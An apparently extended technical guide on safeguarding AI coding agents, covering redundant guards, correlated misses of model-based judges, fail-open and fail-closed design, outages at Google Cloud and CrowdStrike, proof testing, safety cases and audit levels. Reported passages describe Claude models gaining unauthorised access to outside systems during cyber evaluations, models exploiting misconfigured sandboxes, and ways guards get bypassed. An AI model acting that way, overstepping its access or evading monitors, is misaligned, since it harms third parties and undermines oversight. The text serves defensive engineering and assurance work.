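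Faults that both systems share need their own term. If an assessor believes there is a probability C of such a fault, and cautiously assumes that it would defeat both systems every time, the bound becomes:

C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

Littlewood and Rushby suggest plausible values for a well-designed safety system: 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for pA and 10⁻² for pB. These values give a result of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of which comes from C.

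The company would find it difficult to justify such a small C because both its guards get approval information from the same identity service. If the assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that this service can be made to report false approvals, the bound is slightly over 1%, no better than for a single guard. To meet its target, the company needs C below about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. It could lower C by having engineers sign approvals with their own keys and having the tiny guard check the signatures directly.

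pB is also a matter of judgement. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody had experience of estimating such probabilities, and they chose 10⁻² to be cautious. If an assessment test reveals even one failure in B, the claim of perfection is gone and B has to be replaced entirely. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the method to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. One difficulty remains in this line of work, which is that an assessor's doubts about the two channels may be connected. Someone who sees A fail a test may start to wonder whether the engineers understood the requirements for B.

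### How often AI guards fail together

If both guards are model-based, neither can serve as B, because nobody can plausibly claim that a large neural network is perfect. Two guards built on the same model also share what it learned in training, including its blind spots.

Designs with many layers still have this difficulty. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose an operating-system layer that checks an agent's identity, inputs, memory and actions. One of its input filters is a language model, and they acknowledge that an attacker who understands this filter could write text that it misses. The other layers reduce this risk but do not remove it.

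Some of AgentKernel's layers also rely on each other's results. Before a tool runs, one stage lists what the tool may do, using labels that record where the agent's information came from. Hooks in the operating system's kernel then enforce that list. The hooks can stop a tool from exceeding the list, but they can't correct a list that permits too much. If an attacker blurs the boundary between trusted and untrusted text, the labels may be wrong, and the hooks will enforce a list based on them. An assessor should therefore not count the two stages as independent checks on whether an action is permitted.

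Yang (2026) measured how often guards miss the same actions in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. He tested one rule-based guard, made up of 174 text patterns, and four language models acting as judges. Of the 1,119 proposed agent actions in the test, 560 were ones that a guard should block. Two typical pairs gave these results:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses measured |
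|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule-based guard and a Claude model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

In the beta-factor model, the result for the two Claude models corresponds to a b of about 46%. If that share applied to two guards that each missed 1%, adding the second would only cut the company's unauthorised changes from 3.65 to about 1.7 a year. Buying the second model from another developer would probably not help much. Where Yang had reliable records of which model had answered, pairs from different developers overlapped about as much as pairs from the same developer.

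The rule-based guard and the model did better because they missed different actions. Yang found no correlation between their misses, but says he did not establish independence. The pair had only seven joint misses, which by a rough calculation is still compatible with a b of 12%. The experiment therefore supports choosing different kinds of guard, but can't show that b is below the 1.8% the company needs.

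There are other reasons for caution. The rule-based guard missed 52.9% of prohibited actions in a test set about cloud services and similar systems, which its rules did not target. On risky scripts collected by another research team, every guard missed most cases, and the rule-based guard's failures overlapped more with the models'. None of the tests included an attacker who adapted to the guards, and such an attacker would look for actions that both miss.

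A guard's own miss rate is also a poor guide to how much protection it adds. When Yang gave the rule-based guard extra rules for cloud services, its miss rate on prohibited actions fell from 13.9% to 11.1%. But any three of the four models together already stopped every additional action it caught, so the combined system was no safer. The company should therefore test a candidate on the commands its existing guard misses.

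Those commands also limit what a model-based guard could contribute. The company's present guard is rule-based, so a model would at least be a different kind of check. But if the model missed 17% of prohibited commands, as Anthropic's auto mode did on real cases, the pair would let through 0.62 changes a year even if the two guards failed fully independently. That is much lower than 3.65 but still six times the target.

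### Attempts that reach neither guard

These figures assume that every attempt reaches the guards, but 1% still use the old maintenance script, which bypasses the existing guard. If the new guard is on the same route as the existing one, those attempts will bypass both, and 3.65 unauthorised changes a year will succeed however good the guards are.

The new guard could instead sit at the database, which every change has to reach, including those made by the script. Guards in different places can cover different routes, as the guardscope measurements suggested. The table compares the options, taking into account the existing guard's 99% coverage and 0.1% downtime. It assumes that two guards on the same route go down together and that the database guard is always in service.

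| Arrangement | Unauthorised changes a year |
|---|---|
| Existing guard alone | 7.6 |
| Second guard on the same route, b = 10% | 4.4 |
| No second guard, but the script's route closed | 4.0 |
| Second guard at the database, b = 10% | 0.43 |
| Guard at the database with a 1% chance of being imperfect | 0.08, plus the effect of shared faults |
| Target | 0.1 |

Closing one forgotten route helps slightly more than buying a second guard for the main route, and is probably much cheaper. The last arrangement does best because Littlewood and Rushby's bound applies to every way the existing guard can fail. Multiplying that guard's overall probability of failure, 0.021, by 1% gives 2.1 × 10⁻⁴. But C can then be no more than about 6 × 10⁻⁵.

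### False blocks and the logic that combines the verdicts

If either guard can refuse a command, their false blocks add up. Two guards that each wrongly refuse 0.4% of the coding agent's 10,000 daily calls would cause up to 80 false blocks a day, compared with 40 for one guard. Predictions based on each guard's separate rate can also be too low. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found that a stack of safeguards around a chat model refused harmless requests more often than the results for the individual safeguards had suggested.

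The company could reduce false blocks by refusing a command only when both guards flag it. But a miss by either guard would then let the command through, so each guard would be a single point of failure.

More elaborate logic can fail in less obvious ways. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in February 2005, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one judged healthier was in charge, but a fault kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels and could raise its own alarm, but the warning computer discarded that alarm unless both control computers had failed. The aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended that the separate unit always be able to trigger a warning.

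A program that combines the two guards' verdicts into one decision can cancel a correct refusal in the same way. Putting the guards in series, with no program above them, is safer. The existing guard passes on only the commands it allows, and the database guard makes its own check before anything runs, so neither can overrule the other's refusal.

The company also has to decide how to count commands that a guard refers to a person. One of Yang's models referred 47 of the 560 prohibited actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as stopped and 9.8% if they did not. Since people often approve dangerous commands, the company should count referrals as stopped only at the rate its engineers refuse such commands in drills.

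A second guard also brings more code to audit, another component to update and another set of administrators who can change it. For the software company, the tiny guard at the database is still worth adding because it covers the forgotten route and is small enough to verify. A second language model on the main route would be harder to justify because it would cost more to run, add false blocks every day and leave the script's route open.

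## Choosing what happens when the guard fails, and keeping it in service

Every production change has to pass the tiny guard at the database, so if that guard crashes, nobody can change production. A guard that actions cannot bypass is a single point of failure for the service as well as for safety, and the more actions it covers, the more it stops when it breaks. A fault in security software caused worldwide outages among CrowdStrike's customers in 2024, and a fault in policy-checking software caused a worldwide outage at Google Cloud in 2025.

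### Google Cloud's policy check

When a program sends a request to Google Cloud, Google first checks that the request is authorised and within the customer's quota. Service Control, the central program in this check, runs as a separate copy in each region and reads its policies from a regional database, but Google copies policy changes to all these databases almost at once. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reprints Google's incident report on how this arrangement failed.

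On 29 May 2025, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control. Engineers released the code one region at a time, which normally limits the damage from a fault. But the new code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the release, so the code reached every region without running in any of them. The code also had no error handling for a missing value.

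On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the databases and spread around the world within seconds. Each regional copy of Service Control read the blank fields, ran the new code and crashed, then crashed again each time it restarted. Customers of Google Cloud, Google Workspace and Google's security products saw a rise in failed requests.

Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had built an off switch for the new check and finished applying it everywhere about 40 minutes after the outage began. In some larger regions, however, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they depended on, and one region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google had not programmed the copies to retry after random delays that grew with each failure. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on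 the GCP public incident write-up* (2025), a blog post on the outage, suggests that such behaviour is hard to test because a system rarely runs in the state that follows a mass restart. A thousand agents that all retry the moment their guard returns could overload it in the same way.

*When Red Buttons Aren't Enough* (Congdon, 2025) offers two possible explanations for Google's confidence in the change. The engineers may have thought the gradual release protected them, not knowing that the new code wasn't running. Or they may have thought the off switch was enough protection. The switch did work, but only after the failure had gone global.

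Google promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one of its checks breaks. Congdon calls this wise, and for quotas it probably is, because a customer who exceeds a quota for an hour usually does limited harm. But if an authorisation check failed open, a crash could expose one customer's data to another. Google's report does not list which checks will fail open, and a company that copies the promise should decide for each rule whether its check should fail open.

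### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike sells a sensor that runs on customers' computers, looks for signs of an attack and can block malicious programs. Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel and starts early, so that it can catch attacks that begin before ordinary programs load. CrowdStrike puts new versions of the sensor through a long series of tests. It also sends frequent updates that describe new attack patterns, and these contain only data for the existing code to interpret.

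CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage of 19 July 2024 to one of these data updates. In February, a new version of the sensor introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm at first because the tests and early updates all had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), four updates of this type in March and April worked as expected.

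The July update included a pattern that needed the 21st value. The sensor tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's separate program for validating updates had approved the file because it was based on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. The Hacker News (2024) reports that millions of Windows devices were disabled. Ten days later, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

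The sensor crashed the machine it was protecting, because a fault in the kernel can stop everything on the computer. This failure was neither open nor closed. A guard that shares a process with the harness can crash the harness in a similar way. A company can choose how its guard fails only if some other component keeps running after the guard crashes and can carry out the choice.

### Failing open, failing closed and running with less

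If the guard is a separate process, the harness usually needs a rule for what to do when it gets a timeout, an error message or a garbled reply instead of a verdict, and the default may surprise whoever wrote the policy.

Claude Code, for example, lets users add "hooks", small programs that can check each tool call. Each hook returns a number when it finishes. In Anthropic's documentation from July 2025, 0 means success, 2 blocks the action, and any other number signals an error but lets execution continue. A Python program normally returns 1 when it crashes, so a typing mistake in the check could let every action through, and the only sign would be an error message. An unofficial guide, claude.nagdy.me, describes a newer setting that makes a failed hook block the action, but on most events the user still has to turn it on.

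For the software company, a guard that is down 0.1% of the time is out of service for 8.8 hours a year. The coding agent makes 3.65 million calls a year, so a guard that fails closed would refuse about 3,650 of them. A guard that fails open would let through about 0.37 unauthorised changes a year (365 × 0.001), against a target of 0.1.

Each unauthorised change that the company avoids thus costs 10,000 refused calls. To decide whether that is worthwhile, the company can compare the harm with the cost of stopping. The agent attempts one prohibited change a day, so for every 24 hours that the guard fails open, one goes through on average. Failing closed is cheaper if:

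cost of one unauthorised change > cost of stopping the agent for 24 hours

If an hour without the agent costs $500, the break-even point is $12,000. Repairing a damaged customer table could easily cost more than that.

The comparison still makes failing open look safer than it is, because it assumes that attempts and outages coincide only by chance. If one in 20 prohibited attempts came from an agent on a long job that keeps retrying until the command works, about 18 attempts a year would continue until the next outage, and all of them would succeed. Anthropic's auto mode limits retries by stopping the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session and asking the user what to do. If there is no user to ask, it ends the process.

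Averages are also a poor guide when the harm is permanent, as with an emailed customer list. The choice should therefore depend on the action:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Cost of an hour's refusal | When the guard is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing code in the agent's own working copy | Yes, through version control | All coding work stops | Allow |
| Restarting a crashed web server | Mostly | The website stays down | Possibly allow |
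| Changing production data | Only with a good backup, and some loss | A planned change waits | Refuse |
| Sending customer data outside the company | No | A message waits | Refuse |

In the table's reduced safe mode, the agent continues only with work that can cause little lasting harm. If nine calls in ten are of this kind, outages cause about 365 refused calls a year instead of 3,650. Something other than the broken guard has to enforce the limits. The sandbox can confine edits to the working copy, and a read-only credential can let the agent query the sales tables without changing them.

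In Anthropic's auto mode, file reads and edits inside a project skip the judging model, partly because developers can review the edits in version control. An outage of that model therefore need not stop these actions.

The company's choice also depends on where it keeps the production credential. If only the guard holds it, a crashed guard fails closed automatically, because the harness has no other way into the database. To make the guard fail open, the company would have to give the harness a spare credential, and any fault in the harness could then bypass the guard even when the guard is working.

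Failing closed would currently reduce unauthorised changes only from 7.6 to 7.3 a year, since most get through because of misses and the unguarded script. It will matter more as the company fixes those. It also stops production changes whenever a guard is down, so each guard in the chain adds to the downtime. If the tiny guard at the database is down for another 8.8 hours at different times, production changes stop for about 17.5 hours a year.

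### Releasing code and policy

Google and CrowdStrike both released code carefully but sent data everywhere at once. In each case, the data caused an outage by making the guard run code in a way that nobody had tried. A policy change can alter a guard's behaviour as much as a code change can, so it needs the same kind of staged release.

CrowdStrike now sends each update to a small group of machines first, then to larger and larger groups. It watches for crashes and false alarms at every step, and customers can decide when to accept an update. Google said it would spread its global data gradually, leaving time to detect problems, and would keep new features in critical programs switched off until engineers enable them.

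Google also said that such a switch would have let it catch the fault in its test environment. Surfing Complexity questions this, since it is not obvious that engineers would have run the faulty code there. A switch controls when new code starts, but to find the fault, somebody would still have to run that code with a blank field in the policy.

The software company could send a new policy to 5% of its sandboxes for a day. These would make about 500 calls, enough to reveal a guard that crashes or refuses everything. But they would average only one prohibited attempt every 20 days, so staged release is much better at finding false blocks than misses. At each stage, the company should therefore send its own prohibited commands, including at least one for every rule that has changed.

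Releasing changes in stages is harder when they are urgent. CrowdStrike sends out data quickly because attackers invent new methods, and the company running the guard may likewise need to block a newly discovered trick within the hour. It can shorten the stages to a few minutes each, but it shouldn't skip them even when a change only adds restrictions, because Google's faulty code also added a restriction.

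Before release, a program should also check the policy data for blank fields, missing values and references to tables that do not exist. A separate validator is not enough, because it may not match the guard. CrowdStrike's validator and sensor were built for different numbers of values. A company running a guard can avoid this problem by loading each new policy into a real copy of the guard and sending it requests that use every field. CrowdStrike now tests every new update, not just the first of each type, and has added tests in which no field contains a wildcard.

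If a policy fails these checks, or the guard cannot read it, the guard should keep using the last version that worked and raise an alarm. This is usually better than switching off the faulty rule, which lets through whatever the rule would have blocked. An old policy can also be dangerous, for example if it still grants a permission that the company has just withdrawn. The guard should therefore stop allowing production changes if it goes too long without a valid update.

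After the guard recovers, it should check any commands that were waiting when it failed again from the beginning, because they may have lost their approval while it was down.

### Testing that the guard still refuses

People soon complain if a guard refuses everything, but if it allows everything, the fault can persist until somebody notices the damage. To catch this fault sooner, the company can run a regular proof test by sending the guard a forbidden command at fixed intervals, as it already does after each policy update.

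How often to test depends on how often such silent failures occur. Suppose that four times a year something other than a policy update, such as a change to the operating system, leaves the guard allowing every command. If failures happen at random times, each lasts half the interval between tests on average before a test reveals it. With one prohibited attempt a day, the results are:

| Time between tests | Total time undetected per year | Unauthorised changes per year |
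|---|---|---|
| One week | 14 days | 14 |
| One day | 2 days | 2 |
| One hour | 2 hours | 0.08 |
| 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.02 |

Hourly tests would use up most of the company's target of 0.1, so it should test every 15 minutes. The figures assume that a failed test stops production changes automatically. If the test only sends an email, the company has to add the time until someone reads it.

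The test command should start in the sandbox and take the agent's usual route, as in the company's reliability tests. On the live system, it must also be harmless if the guard fails to block it, so it might delete a row from a table that exists only for the test. The company also needs a permitted test command that must succeed, because a guard that has crashed and failed closed would pass a test that checks only for refusals.

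Testing one forbidden command can't show that every rule still works. If the company has 20 rules and tests a different one every 15 minutes, it checks each rule once every five hours. A lost rule can therefore go unnoticed for longer than a total failure, though it lets through fewer forbidden commands.

The company should also set an alarm for when the guard's log stops recording decisions. Its agent makes about seven calls a minute on average, so ten minutes without a logged decision during working hours almost certainly means something is wrong. At night, the test commands ensure there is always something to record. The alarm should also sound when a run begins without monitoring, which was a gap at OpenAI before the July escape.

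Alarms must not depend on the system they monitor. The outage also disabled Google's status page, so Google did not post its first public notice until about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and got no warning.

### Anthropic's unsealed test environments

A safeguard can also be missing because of a wrong setting, even if its code has no fault. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The test environments were supposed to have no internet connection, but after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built them, some did have one, and neither company knew. Unlike OpenAI's agents that month, the Claude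 models did not have to break out.

The models' instructions stated that there was no internet access, an assumption nobody had checked. This made real systems look like part of the exercise.

Anthropic found the problem only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations did not know about the activity until Anthropic contacted them. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that its review had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident from January, so the wrong setting had gone unnoticed for about six months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe.

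Anthropic says careful checks of every internet path before the tests, and live monitoring of the logs, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The equivalent of the forbidden test command here is a program inside the environment that tries to contact an outside address before each run. The run starts only if the attempt fails. This check takes a few seconds, far less time than searching hundreds of millions of transcripts afterwards.

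Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation, tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that it can't, and monitor each run with a program that can end it. It is also building controls to prevent its own staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. When it checked recent internal evaluations, it found more misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

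In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. In a later assessment, it also blamed the models, which were willing to risk harm to finish a task and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been properly isolated. The two explanations are compatible, because a wrong setting had removed the safeguard that should have contained the models' behaviour.

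Such mistakes are not rare, even where engineers focus on containment. In an account of its agent products, Anthropic wrote that containment took the most engineering effort and also produced many of the most surprising security failures.

### False blocks and the off switch

People can also take a working guard out of service on purpose, usually because it gets in their way. Suppose the company's guard wrongly refuses 1% of permitted calls, and the coding agent makes 10,000 calls a day, of which about one is prohibited. The guard then makes about 100 wrong refusals a day for each correct one, so about 99% of its refusals are wrong. If each wrong refusal takes three minutes to sort out, the engineers lose five hours a day.

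After a few weeks of wrong refusals, an engineer would reasonably expect the next one to be wrong too. Reviewers at Anthropic similarly sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

Claude Code has a setting that turns off all permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that some developers choose it, although it can lead to destructive results and is unsuitable outside isolated environments. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed* says that many end up using it. Neither says how many. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of permission requests, so the interruptions seldom change anything. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are harmless and a careful user would also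 accept nearly all of them.

Switching the guard off can do much more harm than the guard's misses. If one engineer in 20 runs the agent without the guard, and those agents behave like the others, about 18 unauthorised changes a year go through. The guard's 1% miss rate accounts for fewer than four. A stricter rule that halved the misses would prevent 1.8 changes a year, but the company would gain nothing if the extra false blocks led engineers to move 0.5% of use outside the guard.

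An assessor should therefore ask for the false-block rate along with the miss rate, and for the share of the agent's work that runs with the guard on. The company also has several ways to reduce the burden without weakening the rules that matter:

- It can set fixed boundaries within which the agent may work freely. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84% in its internal use.
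- It can return the refusal and the reason to the agent instead of interrupting a person. In Anthropic's auto mode, a false block usually costs one retry, after which the agent finds another permitted way to do the job.
- It can fix the few rules that cause most of the trouble. A rule-based guard makes the same mistake whenever it sees the same kind of command, as AEGIS did with the word "or".

A limit on refusals can also fail when the guard repeats a mistake. If false blocks occurred independently at a rate of 1%, the chance of three in a row at any given point would be one in a million. But an agent that writes several similar queries could get three false blocks in its first minute, and the company would have to stop the job or ask a person each time.

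Some exceptions will still be necessary. Auto mode initially trusts only the current project and its usual remote copies, and Anthropic's configuration guide explains how an organisation can add other trusted places. This is safer than a general off switch because the exception covers only the named places. Auto mode also discards some broad exceptions that users granted earlier, such as permission to run any script, because they would let the commands most able to cause damage run without the judging model seeing them. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such exceptions is bound to be incomplete.

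The company should record the exact action each exemption covers, the reason for it, who requested and approved it, and its end date. It should keep the same record when an emergency requires switching off the whole guard, such as when a false block prevents engineers from repairing the website. Two people should have to agree to switch the guard off, an alarm should sound for as long as it is off, and it should turn back on automatically after an hour.

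The old maintenance script with its own database password is in effect an exemption that nobody recorded. If the password had been set to expire, the script would have stopped working, and anyone who still needed it would have had to explain why.

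## Writing the safety case and having it judged independently

The software company has now put the tiny guard at its database, revoked the old maintenance script's password and made both guards fail closed. It wants to promise customers no more than one unauthorised change to production data in ten years. Customers who can't inspect the system need a reason to believe the promise.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Under this approach, a regulator sets a goal, and the people responsible for the system have to argue that their design meets it.

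### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "every change the agent makes to production data passes through the database guard". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test result or a proof. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and is the part writers most often leave out. Feakins and colleagues found a published outline for AI systems that gave evidence for the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", but no argument connecting the two.

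Suppose the coding agent makes 50 test changes, and all 50 appear in both the database's own record and the guard's log. This supports the claim about coverage only if the 50 changes used every route to the database. Such a condition is called a warrant. A reason the claim might still be false, such as an account created after the test, is called a defeater.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses both terms in a worked case for a coding agent at "RobotCorp". Managers there are deciding whether to fund more work on the project, so the case is limited to the claim that RobotCorp could show the agent to be safe once it has built the planned controls and collected the evidence. A reviewer needs to know which decision a case supports, because evidence that justifies another month of funding may be far too weak to justify access to production.

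### A short case for the coding agent

The software company's top claim is that, over the next 12 months, the coding agent will cause unauthorised changes to production data at an average rate of no more than 0.1 a year. An unauthorised change is any change to a live record for which no engineer signed the exact command. The system includes the model, the harness, the sandbox, both guards, the policy store, the identity service and the people who administer them. The case assumes at most 365 prohibited attempts a year.

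Reviewers need these definitions to judge a safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. The argument did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They could not tell whether the case covered the language model alone or also its tools and guardrails. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

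Five claims support the company's top claim. The evidence comes from the methods in "Auditing and verifying the enforcement code and the policy" and "Setting a reliability target and testing against it", and from the coverage, separation and failure tests.

| Claim | Evidence | Warrant |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage:** every change by the agent passes through the database guard | Records of 50 test changes, and a list of the accounts that can write to production | The tests use every route, and the list is complete |
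| **Separation:** the agent cannot alter either guard, or any of their inputs except the proposed command | A trace of everything the guards depend on, and a record of who approved each update | No administrator's credential is within the agent's reach |
| **Correctness:** there is at most a 1% chance that the database guard has a fault that could let a prohibited command through | A proof about the code, and a line-by-line review by someone who did not write it | The specification matches what the company means by an approval |
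| **Failure rate:** the existing guard lets through at most 2% of prohibited attempts | 1,000 prohibited test commands, of which it missed 10 | The tests resemble what the agent will attempt in service |
| **Behaviour in failure:** if either guard stops working, production changes stop | Drills in which engineers shut down each guard, and results of the forbidden test command sent every 15 minutes | A failed test stops changes automatically |

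The argument is that a prohibited change has to get past both guards. Ten misses in 1,000 tests give a 95% upper bound of about 1.7% on the miss rate, so a claim of 2% leaves a small margin. Multiplying 2% by the 1% chance that the database guard is imperfect gives 0.0002. At 365 attempts a year, the expected number of unauthorised changes is 0.073 a year, which is below 0.1.

The company also needs evidence from daily operation. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) uses the example of a purchasing agent that may order only from approved vendors. A signed record linking the vendor lookup, the policy decision and the order proves that this rule operates. For the coding agent, an equivalent record would link an engineer's signed approval to the command and then to the rows that changed. The company should start from the changed rows and trace each one back to an approval,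 because the guard's log omits any change that bypassed the guard.

The case lapses after 12 months, or earlier if any of these things happens:

- The company changes the language model, the policy, the code of either guard or the routes to the database.
- The guards record more than 50 prohibited attempts in a month, which would rarely happen by chance at one a day.
- Somebody finds a vulnerability in a component that the case relies on.
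- The database guard allows a single prohibited command, in a test or in service.

When the case lapses, the agent goes back to a read-only credential until someone updates the case and a reviewer accepts it. Without this consequence, the conditions would be easy to ignore. Google DeepMind's case had no such conditions, although its argument depended on Gemini lacking certain abilities. The reviewers pointed out that some of these abilities make a product more useful, so the developer would be working to improve them.

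### Three defects in the case

A hostile reviewer looks for ways the top claim could be false even though every document is genuine. The company's case has at least three such weaknesses.

The coverage claim relies on a list of the accounts that can write to production. Suppose this list is an email from the head of the database team that names the database guard's account and adds "there are no others". He probably believes this, but he would have written the same email while the old maintenance script still had its password, because nobody had recorded that exemption. The reviewer should ask to query the database for the list herself.

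Google DeepMind's case had a similar weakness. It argued that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system under comparable oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause it. The case labelled its evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting the premise. They also found counterexamples, including a 2012 incident at the trading firm Knight Capital. Without anyone hiding anything, a faulty software release sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

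The reviewer finds a different problem with the failure rate by asking how the company produced its 1,000 test commands. A program made ten variations on each of 100 templates, and all ten misses came from one template. The result is therefore closer to one miss in 100 tests than to ten in 1,000. The 95% upper bound rises from 1.7% to about 4.7%, and the expected number of unauthorised changes rises to 0.17 a year, which is above the target. These figures still assume that the 100 templates resemble the agent's real attempts.

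The most serious defect is missing from the table. The company multiplied 2% by 1%, which assumes that the guards share no faults, but it never stated this as a claim, so nobody had to provide evidence for it. Both guards check engineers' signatures, and the reviewer discovers that both get the list of valid signing keys from the identity service. Anyone who can add a key to that list can sign approvals that both guards will accept. If the reviewer puts the chance of such a fault at 1%, and cautiously assumes that it would let every attempt through, the expected number of unauthorised changes rises from 0.073 to about 3.7 a year.

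The company can move the list of keys into the database guard's own configuration, where any change needs approval from two teams. It should also add a sixth claim, that the chance of any remaining shared fault is small enough. Once the company has repaired its tests and can support the 2% figure, that chance can be at most about one in 13,500 if the system is to meet its target. It's hard to see what evidence could justify a number that small. If the reviewer will accept a claim no stronger than one in 1,000, the case supports a rate of about 0.44 unauthorised changes a year, or roughly one every two years, and the company should promise its customers that rate instead.

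### How independent the reviewer should be

The engineers who built the guard are poor judges of the case because they are likely to repeat their own mistakes when they check it. IEC 61508, the industrial standard that defines safety integrity levels, sets a minimum independence for whoever assesses a safety system:

| Level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | A person with no direct responsibility for the work |
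| SIL 2 | Such a person, or a separate department |
| SIL 3 | A separate department, or a separate organisation |
| SIL 4 | A separate organisation |

At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the choice depends on the project. Reasons for choosing the more independent option include a novel or complex design, new technology, and a team with little experience of similar systems. The company's target falls just short of SIL 1, so an engineer from another team would be enough by this table. But an outside reviewer would be a sensible choice, because most of these reasons apply to AI agents and the company will earn money from its promise, which gives everyone on its payroll some interest in a favourable verdict.

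Outside review takes time, even for a single document. The six people who examined Google DeepMind's safety case each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had little contact with the company and no access to unpublished hazard analyses.

### What an auditor needs to see

An independent reviewer who sees only what the company chooses to show can still reach the wrong conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable models. Each level indicates how much confidence an audit deserves.

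| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the system from the outside, with safety filters on and off, a few internal documents and key staff | Differences between documents and practice, and anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Some of the system's inner workings, samples of logs, full safety cases, records of incidents and staff from several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
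| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data, staff and decisions, with authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. In January 2026 they judged that auditors could already work at AAL-1 and expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-year, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 still needed research. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Higher levels also require more independence, and from AAL-3 someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor.

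AAL-3 describes how thoroughly the auditors looked, whereas the safety integrity level SIL 3, which is easy to confuse with it, is a requirement the safety system must meet. Auditors could therefore complete an AAL-3 audit and be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

The software company isn't a frontier developer, but the levels help show which defects an auditor would find in its safety case. An auditor working to AAL-1 takes most of the company's statements at face value and would probably accept the database manager's email. Auditors working to AAL-2 rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves and rerun a sample of the company's tests. They would probably find the forgotten account and could notice that the 1,000 commands came from 100 templates. Finding the shared list of keys would depend on whether they examined the identity service.

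Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge the whole from one well-behaved part. This can happen when auditors examine a company's most visible system and miss a riskier one elsewhere. For example, an audit of the coding agent's guard could be entirely correct while another team's agent writes to the same database without a guard. It can also happen when the company changes a setting after the audit. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true, much like the lapse conditions in the company's safety case.

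Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they may benefit if audits become routine. That is a reason to be cautious about their recommendation that everyone be audited, but it matters little to their analysis of what an auditor can find with a given level of access.

### The criticism of frontier AI safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* questions whether AI developers use safety cases in a way that makes them worth having. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) and similar work justify the approach partly by its record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record is relevant only if AI developers also adopt the methods behind it. In those industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and they update it until the system goes out of service.

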